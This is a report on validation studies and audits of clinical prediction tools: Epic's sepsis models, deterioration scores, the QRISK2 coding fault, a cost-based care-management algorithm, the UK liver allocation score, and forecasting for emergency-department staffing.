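| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
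| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians suspected sepsis | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The second model is clearly better than the first, which ran in the background at the same sites and had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%. Wong and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from retraining, since they did not test the new model without retraining. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 for the second model, which was closer to the independent results than its figures for the first model had been.

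The sites with the highest AUROCs did not get the earliest warnings. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median encounter lasted about five hours, and most sepsis began in the emergency department. Emergency departments see many patients who are not very ill, and a model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. But there is less time to give a warning. Michigan and Oregon had sicker patients who stayed longer and tended to develop sepsis later.

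The same effect appears within a single health system. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters at Mass General Brigham, but 68% of those were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. For individual predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall figure would therefore mislead a hospital that plans to use the model on its wards.

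If the excluded patients, who had no usable score, count as missed cases, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan, 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

### Comparison with clinicians' own recognition

Wong and colleagues tested whether the second model also relied on clinicians' suspicions by counting only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. This lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.03 at any site. The second model did much better than the first, for which Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.47.

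The study could make the second model look better than it is, because it could not count untreated sepsis and because doctors saw the alerts during the study. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, that patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. The sepsis rate stayed steady at all four sites, which suggests that this was uncommon.

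Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They report that accuracy under the Sepsis-3 definition did not fall when they dropped the scores that came after the first culture or antibiotic order, but they had already set the start of sepsis at the first culture or antibiotics, so there was little left to drop. When they dropped the scores after the first lactate order instead, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The second model can probably find some patients before clinicians suspect sepsis, but how well it does so is less certain than the four-system study suggests.

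### Counting by patient or by prediction

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second model, without retraining it, on 31,951 hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they calculated it by patient and 0.62 when they calculated it by prediction.

The patient-level analysis used one score per hospitalisation. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient did not develop sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one.

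This method tends to make the model look more accurate than it is. It excludes false alerts that patients with sepsis set off more than eight hours before it began. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off false alerts, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The method also relies on hindsight, since staff on the ward don't know in advance when sepsis will begin.

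Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the researchers took the patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. With each prediction counted separately, the positive predictive value (PPV) was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

This method has biases of its own. A warning that comes nine hours before sepsis counts as false, even if it gave staff useful time to act. A patient who stays for a week contributes many more predictions than one who stays for a few hours. The method also leaves out sepsis that began before the first check, which takes place two hours after admission.

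Other teams that evaluated the model prediction by prediction got better results. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both teams had retrained the model, which may explain part of the difference. The averaging may explain another part. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, which compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. The other teams pooled all their predictions, so their AUROCs also reflected the model's ability to give higher scores to new arrivals, who are more likely to develop sepsis soon, than to patients who had been in hospital for days.

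The number of alerts staff would have to check to find one followed by sepsis also depends heavily on the time window. At Michigan, it would be 69 for sepsis within four hours, 35 for sepsis within 12 hours, and 8 for sepsis at any time during the rest of the stay. The right way to count depends on what the hospital does with an alert. Counting by patient over the whole stay makes sense if the hospital adds the patient to a watchlist once, but it should count every alert if each one interrupts a nurse.

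### What silencing does to accuracy

Few hospitals would let a model interrupt staff every 15 minutes about the same patient. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. They recommend silencing because it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were still false. But in a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, silencing alerts for the same eight hours lowered the AUROC by prediction from 0.62 to 0.53.

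An early false alert can block a later correct one. In a hypothetical case, a patient's score passes the threshold at 1:00 a.m., a nurse finds nothing wrong, and the system shows no further alerts until 9:00. The score passes the threshold again at 5:00, and sepsis begins at 9:30. The first alert counts as false because it came more than eight hours before sepsis began. An alert at 5:00 would have been correct, but the system doesn't show one until 9:00, so staff get half an hour's warning instead of four and a half hours.

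The simulation may overstate the harm from silencing alerts. A nurse who checked the patient at 1:00 may watch him more closely afterwards, and the AUROC does not account for that. A hospital could also let a sharp rise in the score trigger an alert during the silenced period, but neither team tested this. Still, validating a model without its silencing rule does not test the system that staff will use.

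### Three definitions of sepsis

The three definitions of sepsis that Dutta and colleagues applied serve different purposes. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3. The US government judges hospitals' sepsis care by SEP-1, which requires signs of inflammation and organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event, a stricter definition for public health surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment along with organ damage. Dutta and colleagues calculated the PPV and warning time using thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity.

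| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1 and its highest PPV on Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had trained it on. These results are compatible because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many cases as SEP-1, which raises the PPV. A flagged patient was almost six times as likely as the average patient to have sepsis under SEP-1, and about four times as likely under Sepsis-3.

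Warning times also depend partly on when sepsis is considered to begin under each definition. The median onset was 5.8 hours after arrival under SEP-1 but only 1.7 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which left the model much less time to give a warning. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore run the same model equally well and report quite different accuracy and warning times.

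### Six deterioration scores at Yale

Deterioration models predict transfer to intensive care or death from any cause, including sepsis. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Three of them, eCART, the Rothman Index and Epic's Deterioration Index, come from commercial AI models. The other three, NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS, add up points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can calculate them by hand.

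The table uses the higher of the study's two alert levels. For that level, the researchers matched each score's specificity to that of NEWS. In all, 16,693 patients deteriorated.

| Score | AUROC | Patients flagged | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 50,512 | 10,924 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 8 hours |
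| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 | 5 hours |

At the lower alert level, Epic's index flagged 6,170 more patients than NEWS, a free score that needs no computer, and caught 370 fewer deteriorations. Both gave a median warning of 31 hours. eCART caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS at that level while flagging 41,540 fewer patients, so the study doesn't show that simple scores are always better.

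Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART, and Edelson also owns part of AgileMD, so they had a financial interest in the result. But their comparison doesn't seem biased against Epic's index. Its AUROC at Yale was slightly higher than the 0.79 that Patel and colleagues pooled from seven studies, and about the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80.

The comparison with NEWS is less settled. In earlier studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt, Epic's index appeared to do better than NEWS. The Vanderbilt team counted calls to a rapid response team as deterioration, which would favour Epic's index if staff made those calls after seeing its score. The Yale study could be biased against Epic's index, because staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, while the researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards. If a high Epic score led staff to prevent a deterioration, that score would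 count as a false alarm. The results were similar at hospitals that sent the alerts to nurses' phones and at those that did not, which suggests that any such effect was small. Edelson and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how many of the deteriorations staff had already noticed.

### A model that transferred well

Some models keep their accuracy in new hospitals. Duke Health developed Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department, and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* listed the model's performance elsewhere as an open question. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency department sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, a much narrower range than the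 first Epic model's 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a commercial model for children performed worse in two emergency departments than its vendor had reported, once the researchers accounted for the actual alert threshold and the timing of alerts. They attribute such gaps to differences in patients, staff practices and record-keeping.

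At Summa, Sepsis Watch's PPV, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was only between 18% and 25%, so a hospital would still have to deal with many false alerts. All four sites were emergency departments, where Epic's second model also reached 0.90 at Mass General Brigham. Sepsis Watch might not do as well on a ward full of patients who are already seriously ill.

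## Investigations and audits of faulty risk scores

Validation studies can miss a fault in the software that supplies data to a model at a particular clinic, and they don't test whether the model predicts the right outcome. A software supplier found a fault of this kind in a British heart-risk calculator, and academic auditors found that a US score for rationing extra care predicted a badly chosen outcome. The dispute over the UK's liver allocation scheme is mostly about what the program should calculate.

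### A heart-risk calculator with the wrong codes

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs in England used it to help decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. ClinRisk developed the calculator, and TPP built it into SystmOne, its record software for GPs. In April 2016 TPP discovered that the version in SystmOne could have been giving patients wrong scores since 2009.

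The fault was in the code mapping, the table that matches one set of diagnosis codes to another. GP software stores each diagnosis as a short code, and different systems use different sets. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), QRISK2 used Read 2 codes and SystmOne used CTV3 codes. TPP said that some codes were missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, and that errors in matching Read 2 to CTV3 made the problem worse.

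Suppose the table lacks one of the codes for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. A patient whose GP recorded that code will get the score of someone with a normal heartbeat, which is too low. If the table instead matches a harmless condition to atrial fibrillation, patients with that condition will get scores that are too high.

The online version of QRISK2 worked correctly because the GP typed in the patient's details, so no codes had to be translated. In *In full*, Geddes (2016) told practices on behalf of NHS England that scores inside SystmOne were also unaffected if the GP cleared the form and filled it in by hand. The errors arose when the software filled in the form from the patient's record, or when a practice searched all its records for people at high risk. A search that missed someone could do more harm than a wrong score in a consultation,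 since that patient might never have come in to discuss their risk.

The fault could last for seven years because it was hard to notice. The QRISK2 formula itself was right, so a validation study of it would have found nothing wrong. Most of the errors were small, and a patient whose risk was 12% but whose screen showed 9% looked like any other patient at 9%. Even where staff have a channel for reporting faults, one slightly low score gives them little reason to use it. A practice could probably have found the problem by entering a sample of patients' details by hand and comparing the results with the automatic scores.

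TPP asked GPs to stop using the calculator while it investigated. On 9 June 2016 the MHRA (2016), the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, announced that the problem was fixed. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients had a wrong score, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. Far fewer would have had a score wrong enough to change their treatment, and TPP expected only a "handful" to need another appointment.

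TPP recalculated the scores to find the affected patients and gave practices lists of them in four groups. NHS England's clinical directors ranked the groups by how seriously a patient could be harmed.

| Priority | Treatment at the time of the review | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or higher |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
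| 4 | High blood pressure, no drug for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

The first group also included patients with an original score below 20% who had a condition that warrants statins whatever the score. Practices could settle many cases by phone or from the records. If a patient had moved to another SystmOne practice, the new practice did the review. If the new practice used different software, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, which then ran the NHS's central data services, traced the patient and sent the old and new scores to their current GP.

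The boundaries in the table come from treatment guidelines. Until 2014, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended offering statins to people with a ten-year risk above 20%. It then lowered the threshold to 10% for people for whom lifestyle changes were ineffective or unsuitable. A patient who scored 9% in 2012 but should have scored 15% was therefore not harmed by the error until the guideline changed, unless the wrong score also made them less careful about smoking or diet.

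The MHRA judged the overall risk to patients to be low. Neither its statement nor the NHS England letter identified anyone who had a heart attack or stroke because of a wrong score. However, the review was designed to correct the care of living patients, not to look for such cases, and it would have missed anyone who had already died after a falsely low score.

The new scores could not show who had received the wrong treatment either, because they used each patient's latest data. Part of any change came from ageing, new illnesses or treatment since the first score. Patients already taking statins were the hardest to judge. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so a new score of 8% could mean that the patient had never needed the drug or that the drug was working. Geddes's letter advised GPs to explain this uncertainty and let the patient choose between staying on the statin and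 stopping for a trial period, with a new score every year.

Small errors could still have injured people. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, each has a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, but the software shows 9%, so their doctors do not suggest statins. About 120 of them will have a heart attack or stroke. If statins would have prevented a quarter of these, the fault caused 30. The real total depends on how many patients the fault moved across a threshold, which neither the MHRA nor NHS England published in 2016.

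### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The QRISK2 error came from putting bad data into a sound formula. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a nearly opposite problem in the United States, where a score accurately predicted the wrong thing. Their audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial program that helps health systems choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. At the hospital in the audit, the program automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for care management. It prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

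The program predicted each patient's future medical costs. Cost is a plausible measure of illness because sick people cost more to treat and insurers have complete records of what they paid, but it also depends on how much care a patient receives. If two people are equally ill and one has more trouble getting to a doctor, that person will cost less and get a lower score.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later health and costs, a combination that outside auditors rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. They checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill, using the number of active chronic conditions and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

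At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Yet at equal scores the two groups had similar costs, so the program would have passed a standard check of calibration by race. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients. The program did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have solved this.

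In a simulation, the researchers also replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, compared with 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is the strongest evidence in the audit that the target caused the problem, since the patients and the inputs stayed the same.

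The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target. A condition enters the count only after a doctor records it, so people who see doctors less often may appear healthier than they are. If that applied to the Black patients in the study, the true gap was larger than the audit found. The blood tests showed a gap in the same direction, but results were available only for patients who had been tested.

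The audit measured who was offered help but did not test how much care management improves health, so the severity of the harm to patients who missed out has to be inferred. The number of people affected is also uncertain. Obermeyer and colleagues cited an industry estimate that programs of this kind are applied to about 200 million Americans a year, but that figure covers many products, which may not all have the same fault. The gap was already present in scores from 2013, six years before the audit was published. Doctors could enrol patients whom the program had not selected, but they corrected only a small part of the gap.

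The repair was easier than for many faults because it required no new data. The program's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the developer and the researchers used a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. This experiment does not show that every health system using the product switched to the new version.

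In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring health providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. But the care-management score went wrong because of its target, so a hospital could examine every input and still miss the problem. Scheduling can be unfair in the same way when a clinic double-books patients whom a model marks as unlikely to come.

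### How the liver score measures benefit

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, which has ranked adults waiting for a donor liver since March 2018, also depends heavily on the choice of target. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre usually gave the liver to the patient who seemed to need it most. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals for a national scheme: to prioritise the sickest people, those who would live longest with the new liver, or those who would gain the most life from it. The NHS chose the third, so the score has to predict each patient's survival both with and without the transplant, although only one of these can happen.

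In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe building a separate model for each prediction from national transplant records. NHS Blood and Transplant lists 22 inputs, 16 about the patient and 6 about the donor. The patient inputs include age, blood tests of liver and kidney function, and the type of liver disease. Patients with liver cancer have four extra inputs, including the number and size of their tumours.

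Each model gives the chance that the patient will still be alive on each day for the next five years, or 1,826 days. Adding up these chances gives the number of days the patient can expect to live within that period. The score is the difference between the two totals:

Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant, both counted up to day 1,826.

If the daily chances average 90% with the transplant and 40% without it, the totals are about 1,643 and 730 days, and the score is 913. The program repeats the calculation for every eligible patient each time a liver becomes available, because the result also depends on the donor.

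The score is used to allocate only some livers. For each donor whose liver reaches this stage, the program randomly chooses between two groups of patients. It has a 90% chance of choosing those with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, who are ranked by the score. Otherwise it chooses those with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who are ranked by how long they have waited. Livers from donors who died after their heart stopped go to nearby transplant centres, where doctors choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the period up to September 2025, by which time the scheme had registered about 6,550 adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, counting anyone who registered twice as two. Patients selected using the score received 2,389 livers, a little over a third of the 6,623 transplants in that period.

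### Age, cancer and the five-year limit

Narayanan and colleagues used an invented example to show how the five-year limit disadvantages younger patients. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) estimated how large the disadvantage could be in practice. They calculated scores for 1,808 people who had been assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh and were ill enough to join the waiting list, using their real ages and blood results and realistic synthetic data for the other inputs. These were the median results for two age groups.

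| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is a British measure of liver disease based on blood tests, and patients normally need at least 49 to join the transplant list. The older and younger groups were equally ill by this measure, but the older group's allocation score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get a liver offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

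Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Under the five-year limit, a patient expected to live 861 days without a transplant can gain at most 965 days, while a patient expected to live 263 days can gain up to 1,563.

The case for the ranking therefore depends on whether older patients really would die so much sooner than younger ones with similar blood tests. If they would, giving them priority prevents deaths. But the records may exaggerate the difference. Under the old system, doctors tried to give livers to patients who were deteriorating quickly, and nobody knows how long those patients would have lived without a transplant. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. Their study modelled how the program scores patients with these characteristics, so it cannot show that any particular person died because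 they weren't offered a liver.

Waiting-list records may also help explain why the program associated cancer with longer survival without a transplant. People with liver cancer often join the list because of a tumour, while the rest of their liver still works fairly well. If the tumour grows too large, doctors remove them from the list. A model that leaves out what happens to patients after they leave the list will miss many of their deaths and make cancer look less dangerous than it is. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the figures behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital, although this had been a statistically significant predictor. In April 2025, seven patient charities were still asking in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

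The scheme has also had at least one ordinary software fault. On 11 September 2019, during an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes, an untested change was accidentally introduced into the liver program and altered how many patients appeared in its rankings. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later.

### Whether the scheme saved lives

The main evidence in the scheme's favour is that deaths on the liver waiting list fell significantly in its first two years. Patients also lived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplant did not get worse, as it might have if the program had been giving livers to people too frail to benefit. Before the launch, Allen and colleagues had simulated ranking patients by need, by survival after transplant and by benefit, and ranking by benefit led to the fewest deaths and the most years of life.

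People who helped design and run the scheme produced these results, but they used a national registry and counted deaths, which are hard to misclassify. A bigger problem is that the scheme introduced the score and began sharing livers across the whole country in the same year, 2018, so comparing deaths before and after cannot separate the effects of the two changes. National sharing with a different score might have saved as many lives or more.

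The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's ninety-month review reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. This was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, depending on the year. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before and 9% to 14% after, so only the scheme's better years improved on the old system. The pandemic accounts for some of the variation, since centres chose recipients themselves for over three months in 2020 and several closed temporarily the following winter. The review found no significant change in survival one year after transplant.

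This is all consistent with the complaint about age. According to Attia and colleagues, the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and evened out death rates across ages, which suggests older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting. That is a success if the aim is to prevent deaths in the next few years, but it might not be if the aim is to save the most years of life.

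Death counts also leave out much of the harm that waiting does to people. In the charities' response, a patient who had a transplant at 39 described waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work in the second year. Others reported thoughts of suicide. These accounts don't prove that the score caused any particular delay, and at least one patient quoted was on the variant syndrome list, where the score does not apply. But they do show a harm that neither the score nor the main monitoring figures measure.

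### The official review and the current rule

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme during 2025 and presented draft recommendations to patients that September. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, describes them in detail in *NLOS*. This bile duct disease often begins in early or middle adulthood, and a transplant is the only lifesaving treatment. The draft recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It proposed a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and a single ranking that would include patients with cancer and variant syndromes. It also proposed a tool for calculating scores and said patients could appeal against their priority.

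The proposal would move the scheme from the third of its possible goals towards the first. The Edinburgh figures suggest that this could change who gets a liver, because the younger and older groups had the same median UKELD. If older patients die sooner than younger patients with the same UKELD, ignoring age could bring back some of the deaths that the current scheme prevents. Adding the further clinical factors that the committee requested might reduce that risk, if those factors capture why older patients deteriorate faster.

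The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. Late in 2025, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were still helping to evaluate the proposed changes. PSC Support complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had never been made. It asked that doctors at each centre keep deciding who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because they had used some of these livers for patients whom the national ranking left waiting.

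## Studies of forecasts for beds, staffing and appointments

The liver score ranks individual patients, so an auditor can check whether it ranked each of them fairly. Forecasts of how busy a hospital will be are harder to audit, because they can harm patients whom no one has misjudged. Suppose a forecast for Monday evening is too low, so a manager rosters too few nurses. The triage nurse correctly marks a woman with pneumonia as urgent and the doctor makes the right diagnosis, but her antibiotics start two hours late because every nurse is busy with other patients.

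A shortage of hospital beds can also delay care for people outside the hospital. Patients whom doctors have decided to admit stay in the emergency department until a ward has room, which is known as boarding. They take up cubicles and nurses' time, so new arrivals wait in corridors, and ambulance crews wait outside with patients they cannot hand over. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), in *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, studied three English emergency departments. They found that in a typical department with 25 beds, every five extra medical patients boarding were associated with ambulances arriving 8 minutes later for Category 2 calls, the second most urgent kind, and 52 minutes later for Category 3.

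Boarding may also use up beds, since each extra four hours of boarding was associated with 8.6 more hours on the ward afterwards. In a commentary on their study, Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) argue that boarding causes the bed shortage rather than the other way round, and that a hospital could clear a standing backlog of 20 patients by admitting one extra patient a day for three weeks. This would work only if boarding itself lengthens stays. Sicker patients may both wait longer for a suitable bed and need longer on the ward, although the researchers tried to adjust for such differences.

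### Deaths linked to long waits

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the UK professional body for emergency doctors, publishes a yearly estimate of deaths associated with long waits in England. *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (RCEM, 2026) gives an estimate of 15,860 for 2025. RCEM calculated this by dividing the number of people who spent 12 hours or more in a major emergency department before admission to a ward (1,141,944) by 72.

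The figure of 72 comes from earlier research on 5.2 million patients admitted through English emergency departments between 2016 and 2018, which the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's summarises in *Corridor care and boarding harm*. The researchers used patients' age, sex, other illnesses and deprivation, and how crowded the department was, to predict how many would die within 30 days. For every 72 patients who waited 8 to 12 hours, one more died than predicted.

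RCEM calls its estimate conservative. The research left out waits of more than 12 hours because the records were unreliable, so RCEM applied a ratio from shorter waits to people who waited longer. If the danger keeps growing after 12 hours, the true number of deaths is higher. But the researchers had no measure of how ill each patient was on arrival, and if sicker patients tended to wait longer, some of the deaths would have happened anyway. St Emlyn's points out that the figure is a modelled total, not a count of identified people.

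A separate analysis by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), found a similar pattern among 6.7 million people who visited A&E in 2021 and 2022 and did not need immediate treatment. The odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 2.1 times as high after 12 hours in the department as after two. ONS adjusted for many illnesses and social factors but had no data on crowding, and it does not claim that the waits caused the deaths.

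International evidence is less consistent. Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, pooled 20 studies and concluded that they could not establish a dangerous length of boarding or show that boarding caused deaths. The pooled death rate for 12 hours of boarding was 21.8%, but it fell to 3.9% when they left out one study from India.

Two other studies come closer to testing cause and effect. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) examined England's target of treating emergency patients within four hours, and found that it cut time in the department by 21 minutes for affected patients and reduced mortality by 14%. An Institute for Fiscal Studies summary of the research put this at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. But doctors also responded to the target by giving more intensive treatment and admitting more patients,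 so shorter waits may not explain the fall in mortality.

The review *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* describes a study by Sun and colleagues of nearly a million admissions to 187 California hospitals. They measured crowding by how many hours each hospital spent turning ambulances away. Patients admitted at a hospital's most crowded times had 5% higher odds of dying there, which amounted to about 300 extra deaths. This comparison is the most relevant to forecasting because it depends on when patients came rather than how long each one waited. It could still mislead if patients are sicker on crowded days, as they might be during a flu outbreak.

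None of these studies measured how many deaths result from bad forecasts. Many long waits in England have a cause that managers can already see. RCEM's *The State of Emergency Medicine in England* reports that hospital beds were 93.1% full on average in 2025, and that on an average day 12,906 patients were well enough to leave but still in hospital. A perfect forecast would not free those beds. The 15,860 deaths indicate how dangerous an overfull department can be, but forecast errors account for an unknown, perhaps small, share of them.

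### Staffing for an uncertain day

Since no forecast is exact, a manager has to weigh the risk of having too many nurses against the risk of having too few. Suppose that being one nurse short is four times as bad as having one too many, counting both harm to patients and wages. By the same arithmetic as the rule for treating a patient who may be ill, adding another nurse is worthwhile on average when the chance of needing her is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The manager should add nurses until that chance falls to 20%, which means staffing to the 80th percentile of demand. In general, the right percentile is the loss from a missing nurse divided by the sum of the losses from a missing nurse and a spare one.

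If a hospital's need for nurses follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the 80th percentile is 100 + 0.84 × 15, or about 113 nurses. The table compares staffing at that level with staffing to the mean, counting each spare nurse as a cost of 1.

| | 100 nurses | 113 nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having too few | 50% | 19% |
| Average number missing | 6.0 | 1.6 |
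| Average number spare | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Average cost | 29.9 | 21.0 |

Staffing to the mean leaves the hospital short of nurses on half of all days. A more accurate forecast would let the manager give patients the same protection with fewer nurses. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 15, about 108 would be enough.

The formula can fail badly when the errors have a long tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose the hospital needs 150 nurses on one day in twenty, while demand on the other days averages 97 with a standard deviation of 10. Across all days, the mean is still about 100 and the standard deviation about 15, so a manager who looked only at those two numbers would again roster 113. She would expect to need 150 nurses about once in six years, but she would actually need them about every three weeks and be 37 short each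 time.

Taking the 80th percentile from the actual records does not solve this, because it is only 107 nurses, which would leave the hospital 43 short on the worst days. The rule does not account for those days because it assigns the same cost to every missing nurse, while a ward that is 43 nurses short is probably far more than 43 times as dangerous as a ward that is one short. Rostering 150 nurses every day would be worthwhile only if each missing nurse on a surge day cost at least 19 times as much as a spare one. Keeping extra nurses on call, much as electricity operators hold reserves, is usually cheaper.

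### A staffing forecast in use

*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, by Hu, Chan and colleagues, describes a staffing system tried in a large US emergency department. Managers set the basic nurse roster six weeks ahead, using a forecast based on factors such as the day of the week. A second forecast, made the day before each shift, added recent information such as the number of patients in the department and the weather. If the second forecast showed a need for more nurses, managers offered extra pay to fill the gap.

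The early forecast was wrong by 13.4% on average and the later one by 12.1%, so waiting for newer information improved accuracy only a little. Both were simple linear regressions. The researchers also tried two machine learning methods that were more complex for the later forecast, but neither was more accurate than the regression.

Hu and colleagues compared 57 days of ordinary staffing in 2022 with the next 69 days to see how the forecasts affected the department.

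| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 245 | 249 |
| Nurses on duty, on average | 21.1 | 18.6 |
| Average wait to be seen | 29 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Average time in the department | 9.6 hours | 9.1 hours |
| Patients who left without being seen | 0.10% | 0.11% |

After adjustment for patient numbers, waiting times and other differences, the estimated staffing cost was $162 lower per hour, which would save $1.4 million over a year. The slight increase in waiting time was statistically significant, but the changes in total time and in patients leaving were not.

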